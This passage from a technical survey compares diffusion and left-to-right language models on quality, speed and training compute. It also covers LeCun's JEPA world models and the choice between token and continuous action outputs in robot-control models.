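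The proposed explanation is that a diffusion model trains on the difficult token with many different parts of the answer visible, and some of these versions are easy enough to learn from, while an ordinary model always gets the same left context. Multi-token prediction and easier examples help in the same way. The diffusion objective therefore made the skill easier to learn, but it wasn't required, since an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model also solved every distance after fine-tuning.

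The Sudoku gap can be very wide among larger models. In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) found that the diffusion model Dream solved 75% of their puzzles, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of similar size, solved only 8%. But diffusion models that work in blocks solved at most 28%, and two of them solved 2% or less. Qwen3-8B also scored higher than Dream on all seven other benchmarks, which included school mathematics, programming and translation.

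DiffusionGemma gives the most direct evidence that changing the output format does not by itself make a model good at a task. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model solved none of the test Sudokus as released, but solved 84% after brief fine-tuning on puzzles.

### Quality and speed with the same weights

DiffusionGemma also allows an unusually well-controlled comparison. Its developers converted Gemma 4, an ordinary model with 25 billion parameters, into a diffusion model by further training, and the converted model can still write from left to right. The same parameters can therefore answer the same questions either by diffusion or from left to right.

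| | Diffusion | Same weights, left to right | Original Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Diffusion was nearly five times as fast as the original, even though the original used a small model to draft tokens for it to check. But diffusion scored lower on all three tests. In diffusion mode, the model finishes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, and the later stage of its training favoured speed. It also wrote shorter reasoning, which probably lowered its scores on hard problems. The model began as a left-to-right model and had relatively little diffusion training, so these scores do not show how well a model trained for diffusion from the start could do.

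The report uses an arithmetic problem to show what reading in both directions can do. Asked to evaluate $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$ and put the answer before the reasoning, the original Gemma wrote "−1", worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma gave −25 immediately because it developed the answer and the working together. The developers had switched off hidden reasoning in both models. With it on, an ordinary model can do the working first and still put the answer before the reasoning in its response.

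The speed advantage depends on how many tokens a model fills per pass. *UNIFUSION* (2026) reports that a diffusion model was 17 times as fast as a comparable GPT-2 when it wrote 512 tokens in 16 rounds, but only about as fast when it used 256 rounds. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), a diffusion model at its main quality setting was slower than optimized left-to-right generation. Serving many users at once also removes the advantage, since DiffusionGemma fell behind the original in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. Diffusion models can also need far more computation. In tests by Bertolani and colleagues, Dream used about 1,200 times as many operations as Qwen3-8B to answer school mathematics problems, because it recomputed the whole text in every round.

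### Scarce text and plentiful computing power

Diffusion models usually need more computing power in training than models that write from left to right. One influential estimate was that they need 16 times as much for the same quality of prediction. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The old method scored a diffusion model on predictions made in random order, although no one uses the model that way. When they scored it in the order it actually writes in, the gap was 12.8 times. A newer design that writes in blocks reduced the gap to 7.8 times with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times with blocks of four. With blocks of one token, the model would be writing from left to right, so much of the saving comes from moving back towards the ordinary format.

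The comparison reverses when text is scarce. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on small collections of text, repeated up to 800 times. After one pass through 100 million tokens, the ordinary model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The ordinary model reached its best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then began to memorize the text. The diffusion model was still improving after 500 passes, with a loss of 3.55. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for about four passes in ordinary models and about 100 in diffusion models.

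Diffusion has an advantage because its random blanks turn one text into many different exercises. To test this, the researchers trained ordinary models on the same texts with the tokens in several different orders. Adding orders steadily lowered the loss, which came close to diffusion's with 16 of them. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the variety of prediction tasks in training, so a model that writes one token at a time can have it too.

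How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computing power $C$ at which diffusion overtakes grows with the number of unique tokens $U$ as

$$C\propto U^{2.174}$$

so twice as much text requires about 4.5 times as much computing power. If we extend their fitted curve to the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 405B, the crossover comes at roughly 200,000 times the computing power that model used. The curve rests on collections of at most 100 million tokens, so this figure is only a rough guide. It suggests that diffusion is attractive for specialized fields with little data and much less so for a general model trained on the web.

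### LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

Besides arguing that errors pile up over a long text, LeCun has argued that models should make predictions in an abstract form. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that an intelligent system needs a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions in this way. A camera on a moving car records the leaves of every tree it passes. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a driver does not need to. A model that must predict every pixel spends much of its capacity on such details, while one that predicts a summary can leave them out and keep the fact that the car ahead is braking.

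LeCun's second reason is the limited range of text. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on. Most of that visual data is highly repetitive, so the number of bytes is a weak measure of what a child learns from it. A more persuasive point is that text leaves out much of what people know about objects and movement.

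JEPA puts the idea of abstract prediction into practice. One network, the encoder, turns an observation $x$, such as a few frames of video, into a list of numbers. A second copy does the same for a later observation $y$. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from the first list to the second, sometimes with an action $a$ as extra input. A simple version of the loss is

$$L=\lVert P(E(x),a)-\bar E(y)\rVert^2$$

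where $E$ and $\bar E$ are the two encoders and $P$ is the predictor. The model never has to reconstruct $y$ itself.

The encoders could minimize this loss by turning every observation into the same list of numbers, which would make the prediction perfect but the representation useless. Researchers call this collapse. One common remedy is to update $\bar E$ only as a slow-moving average of $E$, so that training cannot directly adjust the target to make it easier to predict. Another is to add a term to the loss that forces the representations of different observations to spread out.

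To plan with such a model, a robot encodes its camera image and a picture of the goal. It then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoded goal. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories absent from the training data, robot arms using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that planned by generating video. For the longer tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, and the results were sensitive to the camera's position.

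The experiment supports LeCun's claim about efficiency, since predicting a summary took much less computation than generating images. But it compared JEPA with a video generator, so it is weaker evidence against token predictors. People leave most unpredictable detail out of what they write, so a model that predicts words wastes less computation on it than one that predicts video.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reported that recent papers from his circle gave theoretical support to the JEPA objective but found current models brittle. LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), a report from a conference in Paris.

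Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports on a study, released in late October by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot describes the small model as well supplied with data, and if its data suited the test better, the result would reflect the data as much as the objective. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes another project with LeCun, a world model that adjusts while it plans when the lighting or the weight of an object differs from what it encountered in training. None of these results concerns the mathematics, programming and research tasks on which token predictors have advanced most.

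### Whether JEPA and language models lie on one line

Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that language models are a very restricted kind of world model, so the choice between the two is false. A world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a starting state. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is choosing a token, and the rule is to append that token to the text.

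The definition is so broad that fitting it proves little. The rule "append the token" contains no knowledge of the world, and a program that typed random letters would also fit. Dubois acknowledges that everything a language model knows is in how it chooses the token. The argument therefore depends on what the network represents internally, and Dubois relies on experiments such as the one that found a representation of the board inside a model trained on Othello moves. These experiments show that LeCun's contrast between predicting tokens and representing states is too sharp. But the model trained on New York taxi rides had an internal map with impossible streets, which shows that predicting tokens does not guarantee a good representation.

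Dubois's second claim is more useful. It places existing training objectives on a line, with each step taking the target further from the next token:

| What the model learns to predict | Where the training data comes from |
|---|---|
| The next token | Web text |
| Several coming tokens | Web text |
| A summary of the coming text | Web text |
| The model's own next hidden state | Web text |
| The representation of what follows an action (JEPA) | Recordings of actions and their results |

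The first four steps can use about $10^{13}$ tokens of text. For the last step, Dubois estimates about $10^9$ examples, ten thousand times fewer. The transformer also suits the last step less well, since it works best on sequences of discrete items. JEPA models for images and video address this by dividing their input into patches that serve as tokens. Dubois agrees with LeCun that the goal is planning with abstract predictions conditioned on actions, and that current language models fall short of it. They disagree about how to get there, and Dubois expects a gradual route.

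Experiments so far favour the view that abilities change gradually as the output format changes. Training models to predict several tokens or a summary improved planning and programming but changed little on general benchmarks, and no step produced a sudden new ability. *LLM-JEPA* (2025), which LeCun wrote with two colleagues, added a JEPA loss to ordinary next-token training, and the resulting models did better after fine-tuning than models trained on tokens alone. But the largest change in format, from predicting text to predicting the results of actions, also changes the training data. If a JEPA system trained on robot recordings handles objects better than a language model, most of the improvement may come from the recordings rather than the new prediction target.

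### Robot arms as a practical test

A list of tokens seems least suitable as an output for robot control, because joints move smoothly and a late command can be as bad as a wrong one. Developers have tried both token and continuous outputs with similar networks, so we can measure the difference.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) controlled a robot by predicting tokens. It divided each part of a movement, such as the change in the gripper's height, into 256 levels and wrote the level as a token. Because the format was the same as for text, a model trained on web text and images could learn to control a robot without a new output layer. It succeeded in 62% of attempts with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that its robot training had not covered, compared with 32% for an earlier model without web training. The largest version could choose only one to three actions per second.

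Rounding limits precision, but more tokens make the rounding finer. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, 256 levels are about 0.7 degrees apart. Each step then moves the end of a 50-centimetre arm by about 6 millimetres, which is too coarse for threading a needle. Two tokens per joint would allow 65,536 levels, less than 0.003 degrees apart, but would double the number of tokens.

The number of tokens is the more serious problem. Two arms with a total of 14 joint and gripper settings, updated 50 times a second, need 700 tokens for one second of movement. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) found that a high update rate also harms training, because each setting barely changes from one update to the next. A model can keep its loss low by copying the previous token, so it learns little about the task. Teacher forcing had a similar effect on the path-star task.

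They solved this by compressing the movement before turning it into tokens, using a method related to JPEG compression, which reduced the 700 tokens to about 53. A model trained on the compressed tokens performed as well as π0, a leading model with continuous outputs, and needed up to five times less training, but it ran more slowly. π0 starts from random numbers and refines a whole second of movement in ten steps, which took about 100 milliseconds. The token model took about 750 milliseconds because it had to write its tokens one after another with a much larger network.

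Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed one feature at a time in OpenVLA, a robot model that outputs tokens. The original model succeeded 76.5% of the time on a set of simulated household tasks. Producing a series of actions together in one pass, still as discrete levels, raised this to about 90%. Replacing the levels with continuous numbers raised it to about 95%, and adding more camera images and sensor readings raised it to 97.1%. Most of the improvement in success therefore came from no longer producing the actions one by one. The final model also produced actions 26 times as fast as the original.

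Developers have since combined the formats. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues trained the main network to predict compressed action tokens, which made training faster, while a smaller network learned to turn the main network's internal activity into continuous movements. They blocked the smaller network's gradients from reaching the main one because these had slowed training and damaged what the main network had learned from web data. After training, the robot used only the continuous output, which the model could produce quickly enough for the robot to act on.
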